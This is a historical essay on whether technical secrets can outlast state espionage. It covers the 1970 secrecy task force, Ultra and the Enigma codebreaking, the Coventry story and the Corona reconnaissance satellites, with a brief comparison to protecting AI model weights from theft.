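# Technical secrets that withstood state espionage, and whether AI model weights could

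## The claim that no secret lasts, and what would count against it

A technical secret is knowledge about a machine, a method or a discovery that its owner withholds from rivals. Firms keep such secrets to protect their profits, and states to protect a military lead. The United States does this mainly through classification. Officials mark information according to the harm its disclosure would do, and show it only to people who have a clearance and a reason to see it. *Secrecy*, a historical essay on American practice, quotes Edward Shils's 1956 definition of secrecy as "the compulsory withholding of knowledge, reinforced by the prospect of sanctions for disclosure".

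People have long argued about whether rival states always succeed in stealing technical secrets. Those who doubt it can point to a handful of cases: the Allied reading of German messages enciphered on Enigma machines in the Second World War, the American Corona spy satellites, the first stealth aircraft, and differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking technique that a few cryptographers knew for years before anyone published it. People now also argue about the weights of AI models, the files of numbers that determine how each model behaves.

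The most pessimistic official estimate came in July 1970 from a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Department of Defense. Its members thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it was more reasonable to assume others would have it in as little as one, "through independent discovery, clandestine disclosure or other means". The group had first-hand experience of weapons secrets: the physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and Edward Teller and Marshall Rosenbluth were members.

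It was a guess, though, and the task force admitted as much. When the Pentagon asked directly how long secrets last, the answer began "One may guess": perhaps five years on average for tightly controlled information, and no more than one year that anybody should rely on where the information is vital. The two versions don't quite agree, since five years is an unlikely result in one and an average result in the other. Behind them stood a few cases and no count. The Soviet Union had learned very rapidly of the wartime work on the atomic bomb. Britain and China had not been "long delayed" in building hydrogen bombs, in spite of elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. That last example is weaker than it sounds. Britain exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1957 and China in 1967, five and fifteen years after the first American test, and fifteen years is a very long time by the task force's own yardstick.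 (How much of the delay came from secrecy, and how much from the sheer cost of the work, the dates can't tell us.)

The task force also wanted to cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent, because it believed that secrecy slows down the country that practises it. It said the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released the wartime research in 1946. FAS's *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* describes Seitz as an early critic of government secrecy. A country loses little by releasing secrets that would leak within a year or so anyway, so the task force had a reason to favour a low estimate of how long secrets last, though that estimate may still be right.

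Vannevar Bush, one of the chief organisers of American wartime science, had attacked the same idea 22 years earlier, in a speech to newspaper editors on 16 April 1948. The Committee on Classified Information (1956), which the Secretary of Defense had set up to look into leaks and overclassification, reprinted the speech with its report. Bush said the argument that no secret can be kept very long "flies in the face of the facts." His main example was Asdic, now called sonar, which detects submarines with pulses of sound. He said the Nazis knew nothing of the development and lost submarines for a long time as a result. He thought this was the main reason the German submarine campaign started slowly.

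So Bush was answering a common view rather than Seitz. Quist set the two side by side in *Security Classification of Information*, a manual of American practice, and added a line from Hanson Baldwin in 1946. Baldwin held that no military secrets can be kept for long and that, in any case, "there is nearly always a definite time limit on their importance". The second claim makes the first matter much less, because most secrets would only need to be kept until they stopped being important.

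### Three claims in one saying

"No secret lasts" can mean that every secret eventually gets out, that every secret gets out while it still matters, or that a determined state can obtain any particular secret it goes after. People switch between these meanings, and a counterexample to one may not count against the others.

The claim that every secret eventually gets out is close to impossible to refute, because any secret that could be cited as a counterexample has already got out. All the famous successes are known because somebody, often the owner, finally told the story. One good case would refute the narrower claim that an adversary always learns the secret before the owner publishes it. But the answer doesn't matter much, because a secret only has to last until it loses its value. The plan for a landing is worth little to the enemy once the troops are ashore, and Quist observes that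 much classified information needs protection only for a fairly short time.

The much more important claim is that secrets get out while they still matter. Bush needed to refute this claim, and the task force came close to asserting it when it wrote that nobody had ever managed to keep "the truly important discoveries" secret. A single well-documented counterexample is enough to refute a statement that absolute. It would not refute the task force's more careful sentences, because "unlikely" allows for exceptions and an average of five years is compatible with a few secrets that last for thirty. To refute the average, a critic would need to know how many secrets got out as well as how many were kept.

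The task force also wrote that a determined state, given time, "can usually penetrate the secrecy barriers of an open society". Here again, "usually" allows for exceptions. Without that word, a single case of a capable state that tried hard and failed would refute the claim. A defender of the claim could reply that any state that failed wasn't determined enough, but that would make the claim true by definition and therefore uninformative. The only way to rule out this reply is to establish the state's effort separately from the result, by the agents it sent, the money it spent or the listening posts it built. Even a clear refutation would prove only that one defence held against one attacker, so a secret can survive a determined state. It wouldn't show how likely another secret is to survive.

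### What can be secret, and how it ends

Arguments about whether a state "kept the secret" of a technology often go wrong because there are several things it could keep secret. A state may hide a technology's existence, or only its purpose. It may hide the technology's performance, including its speed, range and accuracy, and whether it works at all. (Bush thought it as absurd to tell an enemy about a failure as about a success, since news of a failure saves him the trouble of trying.) It may hide the method, meaning the design and the way of making it. Finally, it may protect the object itself, such as an aircraft, a cipher key or a file, which an adversary may be able to use without understanding how anyone produced it.

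An owner can disclose some of these and keep the rest secret. Officials planned this for new military aircraft in a Defense Department schedule of March 1956, which the Committee on Classified Information also reprinted. They could release the designation and the maker once the project had passed the mockup stage. Photographs of the exterior and performance "in generalities" had to wait until the first production aircraft left the factory. Exact performance, engineering principles and details of hidden armament could not be released in any phase, even after squadrons were flying the aircraft. The committee criticized attempts to withhold more than this. As an example of attempting the impossible, it cited classifying the appearance of a test aircraft that had to roll out of a plant beside a public highway.

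Bush made a related point about the atomic bomb. He denied that there was any "secret of the bomb" in the sense of two or three facts that would fit on a slip of paper. He said the secret the United States had kept during the war was that it was building one. The bombing of Hiroshima ended the secrecy about the project, which is a separate matter from keeping the method secret.

A secret can end through espionage, a leak, inference from use, independent discovery or release by the owner. Espionage covers both human agents and technical break-ins. A leak comes from someone with legitimate access, through carelessness or on purpose, and deliberate leaks are often meant for a domestic audience. The 1956 committee had the strong impression that the deliberate leakers it worried about were people of considerable rank trying to win an argument for their own branch of the armed forces. Inference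 from use is possible, Quist writes, because once a weapon is in service, others can watch it work, learn what it can do and deduce some of its other secrets. This is how the public learned that an atomic bomb can be made to work, which was the task force's own example of a secret nobody could keep.

Independent discovery requires no contact with the owner, so guards and vetting cannot prevent it. The task force thought certain kinds of technical information were easy to rediscover "once a reasonably sophisticated group decides it is worthwhile to do so". Release is the owner's choice, and it is the only one of the five endings that the owner is sure to notice.

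How long a secret was kept therefore needs to be measured in two ways. A secret's life is the time from its creation until a given adversary has it, by any route. The exclusive advantage is the period in which only the owner can use the knowledge. A state may steal the drawings of an engine and still need years to build it, because drawings do not carry tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only through practice. The theft ends the secret's life, but the exclusive advantage continues. The task force seems to have had something like this in mind when it advised the Pentagon to concentrate on protecting detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and to leave most research open.

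Publication does not always end a secret, either. Bush reminded the editors that a newspaper story about the Battle of Midway had given the Japanese order of battle. Any enemy agent could have gathered from it that the United States was reading Japanese code. By Bush's account, the Japanese did not change their codes in response, and the Americans kept reading them.

### A test for a secret that held

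A case counts as a surviving secret only if it meets three conditions. A named adversary must have wanted the secret and had the means to look for it. The protected part must be specified: existence, purpose, performance, method or object. Later evidence, preferably from the adversary's own archives, must show that the adversary did not get that part while it mattered.

The last condition is there because an owner who reports no leak may have missed one. Penetration means an adversary's success in obtaining a secret, whether or not the owner notices. The 1956 committee conceded that it could not judge how serious the Pentagon's losses were, since it could examine only those that had come to light. It thought the unknown losses were "probably the most vicious", because they were likely to include real espionage.

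Bush's Asdic example does badly on this test. Doenitz, who commanded the U-boats, wrote *The Conduct of the War at Sea* (1946) after the surrender, and US naval intelligence published it. He gives quite different reasons for the U-boats' slow start. Hitler had not expected to fight Britain, so the navy had few submarines, was building only two to four a month, and could not expect those it ordered in September 1939 to be ready for about two years. Sagerholm, a retired American submarine officer, puts the force at 57 boats when war broke out, of which 22 were ready for the Atlantic; Doenitz had wanted 300. The torpedoes were also bad, and off Narvik in 1940 the U-boats made 36 attacks without sinking anything.

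One figure in the essay is especially hard to reconcile with Bush's claim. Doenitz estimated that the average U-boat in 1942 sank only about a tenth as much tonnage per day as in 1940. If ignorance of Asdic had held the Germans back, one would expect individual boats to do poorly at first and better later, but the opposite happened. Doenitz was a defeated admiral with a reputation to protect, and his American editors warned that he was rationalizing at points. Secrecy may also have deprived him of some boats, but it is hard to see it as the primary cause when he had so few to send.

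It is not clear that Germany was even looking for the secret. Doenitz writes that German naval intelligence before the war concentrated on the continental powers and attached less importance to Britain. German submariners did know that Asdic existed, so the "complete ignorance" Bush spoke of could at most have been ignorance of the details, and he did not say which. Bush may have been right that secrets can be kept, but his favourite example doesn't show it.

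His other example was the bomb, of which he said, "There was no leak." He meant a leak to Germany and Japan, the wartime enemies, and he may well have been right about them. He was wrong about the Soviet Union, then an ally, as the task force pointed out in 1970. Yet the Nuclear Museum's *Media Censorship* (2018) still describes the building of the bomb as the war's best-held secret. Both judgments can be correct if each specifies whom the secret was kept from.

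### Compartmentation and model weights

The standard defence against spies and leakers is compartmentation, or giving each person only the part of a secret that his or her work requires, so that fewer people can betray the whole. Quist offered a formula in which the chance of disclosure rises with the number of people who know. But compartmentation also keeps the work from people who might have spotted a mistake. The Defense Science Board task force concluded that officials should never have applied "special access", a particularly tight form of the practice, to one programme it examined. Its members thought that such limits could work in the Second World War, when most of the best scientists worked full time on military research, but would be exceedingly difficult in 1970, when many of the competent people had only a loose connection with it. Compartmentation also cannot stop a rival from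 working out the secret independently.

Model weights are a newer kind of secret. An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its examples. This takes enormous amounts of computing for the most advanced models, known as frontier models. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training or knowing how the developer did it.

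The developer of a commercial model discloses its existence and purpose and advertises its performance, so it has to protect the method and, above all, the weights. A thief with an aircraft's blueprints still needs a factory and people who know how to run it, while a thief with the weights needs a data centre. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The file is also hard to split among people who each know a part, because the machines that serve customers must together hold all of it. These are reasons to expect weights to be harder to keep secret than most of what Bush and Seitz had in mind. RAND has drawn up security levels for weights that run up to defence against the most capable states. But weights can't leak through conversation, and far fewer people need to handle them than once needed to know about a bomber.

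How long the weights would have to stay secret depends on why their theft would matter. A year or two may be enough to stop a rival from catching up, since newer models soon overtake the old ones and a stolen copy loses its commercial value. But if the concern is the harm someone could do with the model, the release of a successor doesn't make the stolen copy any less dangerous.

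## Using a secret without revealing it: Ultra

For most of the Second World War Britain, and later the United States, read a large share of the German forces' enciphered radio messages. They called the resulting intelligence Ultra, and most of the public first heard of it in 1974. Ultra was a much better example of a well-kept secret than Asdic, but Bush couldn't have used it in his 1948 speech to newspaper editors because it was still secret.

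Ultra was in one respect harder to keep secret than the atomic bomb. Decrypted messages were useful only if commanders acted on them, but each ship they sank gave the enemy another reason to wonder how they had found it. The Allies therefore needed source protection, which means acting on secret information without revealing its source. A company that sells the public access to an AI model has a related problem.

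The Germans enciphered most of these messages on Enigma, a machine with a keyboard like a typewriter's. Each keystroke sent a current through a set of wired wheels, called rotors, and lit up a different letter. The rotors turned as the operator typed, so a repeated letter came out differently each time, and a plugboard also swapped pairs of letters. The receiver needed a machine with the same settings, called the key, which changed daily. Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* puts the possible variations at six sextillion for a machine that used three rotors out of a set of five, and the navy chose its three from eight. German cryptographers assumed that an enemy who captured a machine still couldn't read the messages without the current key.

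By 1937 Polish mathematicians were reading about three quarters of Enigma messages, according to Deutsch, until German changes in 1938 stopped them. In 1939 they shared their work with the British, who developed the Polish key-finding machine, the bombe, at Bletchley Park. Britain had almost two hundred bombes by 1944 and the United States had more than a hundred, according to *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a once-secret review by Tordella, a senior official of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency.

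Historians still argue about how much this mattered. Campbell, in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, found wide agreement by 1988 that Ultra was decisive in stopping Rommel short of Suez in 1942, in the Atlantic, and in the deception that covered the Normandy landings. He thought it shortened the war by many months and arguably by more than a year. David Kahn, the historian of codes, gave it much less weight. Deutsch quotes him as believing that the Allies would have won even if they had had the worst intelligence and the Germans the best.

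### Keeping the readers few

The rules for handling Ultra survive in an Anglo-American agreement that the U.S. War Department (1943) approved that June. It extended to American officers the regulations already in force where British forces were fighting. In an army or air force entitled to receive Ultra, only the commanding officer, his personal representative and his senior intelligence and operations officers could see a message. They could not discuss it with anyone else or carry it outside headquarters, and they had to burn it as soon as they had acted on it. Only the commander-in-chief's headquarters could keep records. The British thought that a single captured document, careless prisoner or ill-considered attack could lose them the source, probably for ever and on every front at once.

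Churchill had started cutting the list of recipients long before. In October and November 1940 he asked who was seeing the decrypts and demanded a large reduction in what he called a "vast congregation", according to a file described by the history website Ghost Bombers.

Small detachments called Special Liaison Units, which answered to the head of the British code-breaking organisation, received Ultra in special ciphers and delivered it by hand, outside the armies' ordinary channels. According to a postwar study of their work with American commands in Europe, now in the NSA's records, a unit usually delivered messages four times a day and brought the most urgent ones at once. A specially trained American officer signed for each message, briefed the general, and then either destroyed the paper or returned it to the unit to be destroyed. About 28 men held this post, most of them lawyers in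 civilian life and only two of them regular soldiers. They were partly outside the general's staff, which helped them enforce the rules on officers who outranked them.

These precautions made Ultra harder to use. Army headquarters had to decipher it with one-time pads, sheets of random key that are unbreakable if nobody uses them twice. A unit with a cipher machine could handle at least three times as much traffic. The rule dated from North Africa, where the enemy might overrun a headquarters, and it stayed in force in 1944, when that danger had largely gone. Restricting Ultra to a small circle also left few people to notice what a message implied. In early September 1944, a decrypt placed battered panzer divisions around Arnhem, where British paratroops were about to land. According to HistoryNet, the officers at Montgomery's headquarters who had access to Ultra failed to draw the obvious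 conclusion.

### An explanation for every attack

The British invented a spy to hide the source of the information from many of the people who had to see it. Campbell traces the name "Boniface" to an attempt to pass off decrypts sent to the War Office and the Air Ministry as the work of a secret agent. Churchill kept using the name throughout the war. The disguise was sensible because anyone in Germany who heard about Boniface would have looked for a spy and had no particular reason to change a cipher.

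A commander who acted on Ultra also had to disguise it as an ordinary operational order, which could not repeat the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation given in the decrypt. Pilots could be told only details that reconnaissance or some other source might have supplied. Nobody could attack a specific ship or land target revealed by Ultra without suitable reconnaissance as well. The regulations forbade any risk to the source for a "momentary tactical advantage".

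The crew of a supply ship on its way to Rommel would probably see an aeroplane before they saw the bombers, and any survivors would report the aeroplane. In the Battle of Britain, radar provided a cover story, so nobody had to stage one. Tordella thought radar explained the well-placed British fighters convincingly enough to fool the Germans and most of the English.

It didn't always stop the Germans from suspecting something, but they often suspected the wrong thing. After one attack off Tunisia, the German air corps there reported that somebody must have betrayed the convoy's course. According to HistoryNet, which quotes the message, the Germans blamed traitors in the Italian high command. The Allies read that message too. They could keep track of what their adversary suspected, which few keepers of secrets can do.

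### Coventry

In the best-known story about Ultra, Churchill knew beforehand that the Luftwaffe would bomb Coventry and let the city burn, because defending it would have shown the Germans that he was reading Enigma. The raid took place on the night of 14 November 1940 and lasted eleven hours. Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, counts 507 civilians killed and 300 bombers, while Coventry City Council puts the number of bombers at nearly 500. McIver (2002), in *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence*, traces the story to *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 book by F. W. Winterbotham, the RAF officer who had set up the Special Liaison Units. Books by Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson then spread it.

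A German prisoner mentioned Coventry before the raid. *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940*, The National Archives' transcript of an Air Ministry note, cites a report of 11 November that he had told his room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, due between the 15th and the 20th. Another source supplied the code name, Moonlight Sonata, on the same day. According to Gilbert, the code name came from Enigma, and the decrypts gave no clue to the target. The analysts at Bletchley doubted the prisoner's story because they had what they considered fairly definite information pointing to London and the surrounding counties.

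Just after midday on 14 November, Churchill read in a summary that the target was "probably in the vicinity of London", though later news might point to Coventry, Birmingham or somewhere else. That afternoon he set off for a weekend in the country, but after opening a box of secret papers in the car he told the driver to turn round. He explained to his private secretary, John Martin, that he wouldn't spend the night in the country while London was under heavy attack. He sent the Downing Street typists home and two younger secretaries to a deep shelter, then spent much of the evening on the Air Ministry roof waiting for the raid, but the bombers went elsewhere.

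This behaviour would be strange if Churchill had known that the bombers were going to Coventry. The evidence for it is good, since part of it comes from the diary that John Colville, one of the two secretaries, kept at the time. Colville wrote that the Air Ministry was struggling to determine the exact destination. Years later, in an article published by the International Churchill Society, he insisted that no dilemma had arisen. The codebreaker Keith Batey, quoted in The Week's *Did Churchill sacrifice a city to protect a secret?*, remembered that his colleagues were dismayed to have broken no key for several days before the raid. F. H. Hinsley's official history of British intelligence has an appendix of some twenty pages on the question, which Campbell treats as having answered Cave Brown's version.

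Winterbotham wrote from memory, and his memory was poor. He said the Japanese navy used Enigma machines, a claim that Tordella, who was well placed to know, called absurd.

Ghost Bombers points out that the daily files of what the head of the secret service sent to Churchill survive only from March 1941, so nobody can now check what was in the box Churchill opened in the car. Gilbert's conclusion that the British took every possible countermeasure is also more generous than it needs to be. He describes Cold Water, the counter-plan, as a way of rushing fire engines to the threatened city. The Air Ministry note lists the plan's main features as jamming the German radio beams, attacking the bombers' airfields and the transmitters, bombing a German city, and concentrating fighters and guns, and it does not mention fire engines.

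But the dilemma doesn't make much sense. The Germans steered their bombers along radio beams, and the British were already listening for those beams. Once a beam pointed at Coventry, the defenders could act on it without revealing that anyone had read Enigma. They would have found the beam anyway, so they already had the visible explanation that the rules required.

The Coventry story has lasted partly because it came first. Winterbotham published it in 1974, three years before the government released the first decrypts, and Hinsley's appendix came later still. It is also more dramatic than what happened, which is that Churchill spent the evening on a London roof waiting for a raid that hit Coventry instead. A play in Coventry was still presenting the story when Gilbert wrote, more than thirty years after Winterbotham's book.

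### What the Germans suspected

The Germans investigated Enigma's security repeatedly, and several times they came close to discovering that it had been broken. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's internal study for the NSA, reconstructed the inquiries from captured papers and postwar interrogations. In 1939, after the conquest of Poland, German investigators found decrypts of their own messages among Polish papers. They also noticed that the Poles had paid two mathematics students from Posen exceptionally well. But the officers they questioned had been too senior to know how the work was done, and the young mathematicians who did know had escaped or went unrecognised. The Germans' concern eased after they tightened the procedure for sending message settings and raised the number of plugged letter pairs from six to ten.

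In September 1941 Doenitz noticed that convoys were evading his U-boats. On the 27th a British submarine appeared at a remote anchorage in the Cape Verde Islands where his boats had arranged to refuel, and he told the naval staff that either the ciphers were compromised or there was treason. The staff's report of 24 October examined four suspicious cases, according to Sagerholm's summary of a study by Timothy Mulligan.

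The first was a British message that showed surprising knowledge of U-boats heading south. The staff answered that the boats had used their radios off Spain, and that one of them had sunk a tanker on the way. They thought the submarine at the anchorage was probably scouting likely refuelling places, because a real trap would have involved more than one vessel. The British had also captured a supply ship and a U-boat, possibly with their Enigma machines, but the staff reasoned that the crews had had time to destroy the most important papers. Finally, a British order had routed shipping as if to avoid the U-boat patrols. The staff attributed this to sightings, air reconnaissance and excellent British direction-finding, which locates a transmitter from its signals.

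These answers were reasonable, since direction-finding was good and did find U-boats. But the British were also reading the traffic, with a delay of about 26 hours by October, and all fifteen convoys that month got past the patrol lines.

The plainest warning came in August 1943. Chris Intel Corner (2014), a blog on the history of signals intelligence, reproduces a message that reached the German navy through Switzerland on the 10th of that month. For some months, it ran, the Americans had been deciphering the orders to U-boats, and they were reading all of them. The source was a Swiss-American secretary high up in the US Navy Department. (It isn't clear whether this person was a German agent or had talked to the Swiss, who passed it on. Meyer has the German secret service regarding the source as its best in Washington.)

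The timing was good for the Germans because, Meyer writes, Allied forces had appeared at every U-boat rendezvous between 3 and 11 August, a pattern the cover rule was supposed to prevent. Yet the naval security staff replied that the enemy could not be reading their signals continuously. They allowed that the enemy might have taken cipher papers from a sunken U-boat, ordered an emergency change of settings, and went on blaming radar and treason. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Rebecca Ratcliff's book on German signal security, attributes the failure to entrenched faith in the machine.

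Meyer himself sees more danger to the Allies' secret. In late 1942 the Luftwaffe's chief signals officer called Enigma "only 50 percent secure" and banned operational orders by radio. A prisoner in North Africa told the Germans that the British and Americans were working together with a large joint "park" of punch-card machines, apparently a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Nobody followed it up. By 1944 German officers were acting as if someone was reading their traffic, but they thought traitors were supplying the keys. That year the navy finally assigned a young lieutenant to attack Enigma on paper. Within a few months he had shown how to recover a key from about fifty letters of guessed text. He received a decoration, but the new rotors arrived too late.

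German secrecy also helped. The navy had apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts, and the armed forces' cipher office had not heard about the warning from Washington. Meyer blames a 1940 directive of Hitler's that restricted who could know what. This compartmentation, which the Allies also used as a defence, kept apart the clues that might have exposed Ultra.

So the Allies kept secret how they read Enigma and how much of it they read, which turned out to be enough even though Germany had some suspicion that they were reading it. A wartime paper on field interception, released by the NSA, argued similarly that the enemy might well guess that someone was listening, and would probably do nothing about it, but must never learn how much the listeners understood. Meyer still thought the Allies could easily have lost the whole advantage, and he warned that its survival didn't prove that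 the security rules had been right.

### How much a suspicious loss should count

A simple calculation shows what the reconnaissance flights were for. A German officer might start out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that the enemy is reading the cipher, or odds of 1 to 99. He then loses a tanker in an empty stretch of sea, and judges such a loss to be twice as likely if the enemy is reading the cipher. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, he should double the odds. Seven such losses multiply the odds by 2⁷, or 128, to give 128 to 99, a probability of about 56 percent.

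Now suppose that an aircraft circles each tanker before the attack. Aircraft can find ships without help from codebreakers, so each loss is only, say, 1.1 times as likely if the enemy is reading the cipher. Seven losses multiply the odds by 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, and the officer puts the probability that the cipher has failed at about 2 percent. He would need 49 such losses before he thought the cipher had probably failed.

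These numbers are invented, and real losses aren't independent, since a single traitor could account for several. But the calculation helps explain a fault in the 1941 inquiry, in which the staff took each case separately and looked for the most likely innocent explanation. An officer who starts again at 1 percent every time never gets beyond 2 percent, even with no cover, because he discards the accumulated evidence that would have led him to the truth.

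Cover also makes later evidence less convincing. Suppose a warning like the one of August 1943 is ten times as likely to arrive if it is true than if it is false. It would raise the estimate of the officer who had reached 56 percent to about 93 percent, but that of the officer at 2 percent to only about 16 percent.

The starting point matters just as much, so Meyer's warning has some force. "Out of the question" sounds like a probability well below 1 percent. Somebody who started at one in a million would need twenty losses without a cover story, each doubling the odds, to reach an even chance. Against an adversary that confident, the Allies might have been safe with far less care, though they couldn't have been sure of that at the time.

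### Two scares in the Pacific and a lost year in the Atlantic

The Americans took bigger risks with Japanese naval codes, which were unrelated to Enigma. The story about Midway that Bush recalled appeared in the *Chicago Tribune* on 7 June 1942, and the government made matters worse by calling a grand jury. The case collapsed when the navy would not tell the jurors what harm the story had done.

In April 1943 codebreakers read the itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet. American fighters flew hundreds of miles to meet his aircraft and shot it down. The attack pointed strongly to a decoded message, so the Americans spread a story that coastwatchers had seen him board. The Japanese still did not conclude that the enemy was reading their main naval code. Perhaps they believed the cover story, or perhaps they trusted their codes as much as the Germans trusted theirs.

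Ultra suffered its worst setback without the Germans discovering it. At the start of February 1942, the U-boats in the Atlantic switched to a new cipher, Triton, which the Allies could not read until mid-December. The Germans had already planned the change, and the 1941 inquiry had only made it seem more urgent. According to Deutsch, six U-boats intercepted five out of six westbound convoys in May and June. An adversary can end an advantage like this without discovering the secret behind it, by taking a sensible precaution for some other reason.

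The Allies were not much better at noticing that their own ciphers had been broken. German codebreakers had been reading British naval ciphers since before the war, and the navy ignored the signs for years. According to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, proof came in May 1943 and a new cipher followed on 10 June. Deutsch writes that the Germans had given themselves away by sending U-boats a signal which showed that its contents came from decrypted British messages. The British rules for Ultra were meant to prevent this mistake.

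### Why the silence lasted until 1974

About 13,000 people worked in the two American code-breaking centres in the Washington area, by Meyer's count, and thousands more worked in Britain. Almost all of them kept quiet for nearly thirty years. Recruits at Bletchley had sworn lifelong secrecy (Winterbotham had administered the oath himself), and in Britain the Official Secrets Act gave the promise legal force.

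The silence was not complete, though. A wartime letter from General Marshall, published soon after the war during the Pearl Harbor inquiry, mentioned that the Americans had broken German as well as Japanese codes. In 1967 Kahn wrote that the Soviets had solved Enigma messages. John Masterman described Britain's control of German spies in a 1972 book, published in America to get round the Official Secrets Act, and Campbell thinks a careful reader could have inferred that the British had a very good source. A year later Gustave Bertrand, who had run the French side of the work, told most of the story in French, but few people in Britain or America noticed. The historian Deutsch was astonished at how little anyone had wondered, and he admitted that historians had often relied on the cover stories made up to mislead the Germans.

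Governments stayed silent partly because other countries could use an account of what codebreakers could do in the 1940s to guess what they can do now. Tordella feared that several "lucrative targets" would re-examine and improve their own systems, and he was even glad that Winterbotham's book was so bad. Writers have often added that Britain passed surplus Enigma machines to other governments after the war and wanted to keep reading their messages, or that officials didn't want to give the Germans a new excuse for losing. Habit may have mattered as much as either of these reasons. The British government would not admit until 1980 that it had a secret intelligence service in peacetime, and the files on how Bletchley solved its ciphers were still closed in 1988.

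The secret had served its purpose against Germany by May 1945. Keeping it for another 29 years protected code-breaking against everyone else, though it is doubtful how much this protected it from the Soviet Union, since John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, had passed decrypts to Moscow during the war.

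## Hiding the purpose of something visible: the Corona satellites

The Allies could hide Ultra completely because the sender of a radio message can't tell that someone has intercepted it, but a rocket launch is hard to miss. People could hear even the Thor, a small booster by later standards, from miles away. Anyone with the right receiver could pick up signals from the vehicle on top, and radar could follow it into orbit. So when the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from space, it launched its satellites openly and gave a false account of their purpose.

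The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force ran the Corona programme from 1958 to 1972. Until early 1962 the public knew its satellites as Discoverer, a series of scientific and engineering experiments. The Soviet Union worked out their real purpose fairly quickly. But a government can know that a satellite takes pictures without knowing how good the pictures are, and the United States released no Corona pictures until 1995.

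### How the film came back

American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956, and Soviet radar had tracked them from the first flight. The CIA wanted a replacement before the Soviets shot one down, which they did on 1 May 1960. Kenneth Greer described the replacement in a secret history he wrote in 1973, which the CIA (1995) later published.

A Thor rocket with an Agena second stage carried the camera from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California into an orbit about 185 kilometres up that passed near both poles. The earth turned underneath, so each orbit crossed a different strip of ground. On the early one-day flights, the satellite made 17 orbits, seven of which crossed Soviet or other closed territory. The camera swept from side to side across the line of flight. The ground went by at about eight kilometres a second, so the camera needed a mechanism to compensate for the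 motion and keep the pictures from smearing.

The exposed film wound onto a spool inside a capsule. At the end of the flight, the Agena tilted downwards and released the capsule. Small rockets spun it to keep it steady, and a larger one slowed it until it fell out of orbit. It came down by parachute near Hawaii, where an aircraft trailing a hook tried to catch it in the air. If the aircraft missed, the capsule floated until a plug of compressed salt dissolved and let water in, sinking it so that nobody else could pick it up. The designers had originally allowed one to three days for a ship to reach it before it sank.

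### A cancellation and some mice

The Air Force was already developing a family of reconnaissance satellites called WS-117L. The project was classified but much too large to hide, and the press was calling it "Spy in the Sky". In February 1958 the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA, ordered the Air Force to drop the part that would have used the Thor. Contractors received formal cancellations and were furious. Officials then quietly cleared a few people in the Air Force and the companies, and told them the work would continue. President Eisenhower approved the programme without signing anything. The only original record was reportedly a note that the CIA's deputy director wrote on the back of an envelope.

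Funding was split the same way, with ARPA openly paying for rockets and upper stages through the Air Force while the CIA secretly bought the cameras and film capsules. The managers first planned to explain the launches as experiments within WS-117L, but by August 1958 too many people had identified that project as military reconnaissance. On 3 December the government instead announced a program called Discoverer. It said the first launches would test the vehicle, and later ones would study conditions in space and try to bring back live animals.

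A cover story of this kind needs some real science. The managers asked for three extra launches to carry animals, but ARPA wouldn't pay for them, and the CIA had to go back to the President for more money. Only one flight carried animals. The first four mice died before launch after eating the coating on their cages. Their replacements took off on 3 June 1959 and drowned when the Agena drove them into the Pacific. A British animal welfare society protested to the American ambassador. Two later flights carried instruments to help develop a missile-warning satellite.

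Lockheed, the main contractor, also had to keep the secret from most of its own people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995), about thirty people worked on the payload at the core of the project, out of a workforce that eventually reached about 300. When the satellite had temperature problems, the project team asked the company's other engineers for help but couldn't tell them what was inside the shell. James Plummer, who ran the project at Lockheed, once had to brief a senior Army official who asked many questions but wasn't cleared for Corona, and the official later telephoned Plummer's boss to ask who the idiot was.

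### The failures and the first film

Between February 1959 and June 1960 the programme launched twelve rockets, eight of them with cameras, and recovered nothing from orbit. Its persistence might have made an observer doubt that the Air Force was only trying to recover mice. According to the CIA history, the programme continued because American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many long-range missiles the Soviets had, and U-2 flights couldn't settle the question.

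One of these failures might have put the hardware in Soviet hands. Discoverer II went up on 13 April 1959 with a small biomedical payload and no camera. A programming error made it release its capsule too early, over the Arctic, and residents of Spitsbergen reported seeing it fall. Spitsbergen is Norwegian, but the Soviet Union ran coal mines there. The Air Force searched with aeroplanes and helicopters and never found the capsule, and some Americans involved suspected that the miners had. If so, the Soviets got a device for returning something from orbit, but no film or camera. Because the Air Force had a cover story instead of staying silent about the launch, it could openly ask Norway for permission to look for a lost scientific experiment.

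Discoverer XIII finally worked in August 1960. It carried test instruments and an American flag, and a ship recovered its capsule from the sea. Officials had prepared to switch capsules on the way to Washington if the first one recovered contained film, but this one had none, so they could show it to the press with the President. *The New York Times* nevertheless predicted on 12 August that the same technique would eventually return photographs from reconnaissance satellites.

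A week later, on 18 August, Discoverer XIV took off with a camera, and a C-119 transport plane caught the capsule the next day on its third pass. The film covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. It showed 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites, though less sharply than the U-2 would have. The press release described the orbit and the catch but did not mention the film. Eisenhower was so impressed that he ordered strict secrecy. By the time his order reached the workers, it had been changed into an order to destroy the capsule, so they beat it to pieces and threw it away.

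### From a false purpose to no purpose

Discoverer XXXVII failed to reach orbit in January 1962, and the programme then dropped the name. According to the CIA history, the cover story "had simply worn out". The managers expected to launch up to two dozen satellites a year, possibly for years, and couldn't keep calling them all experiments.

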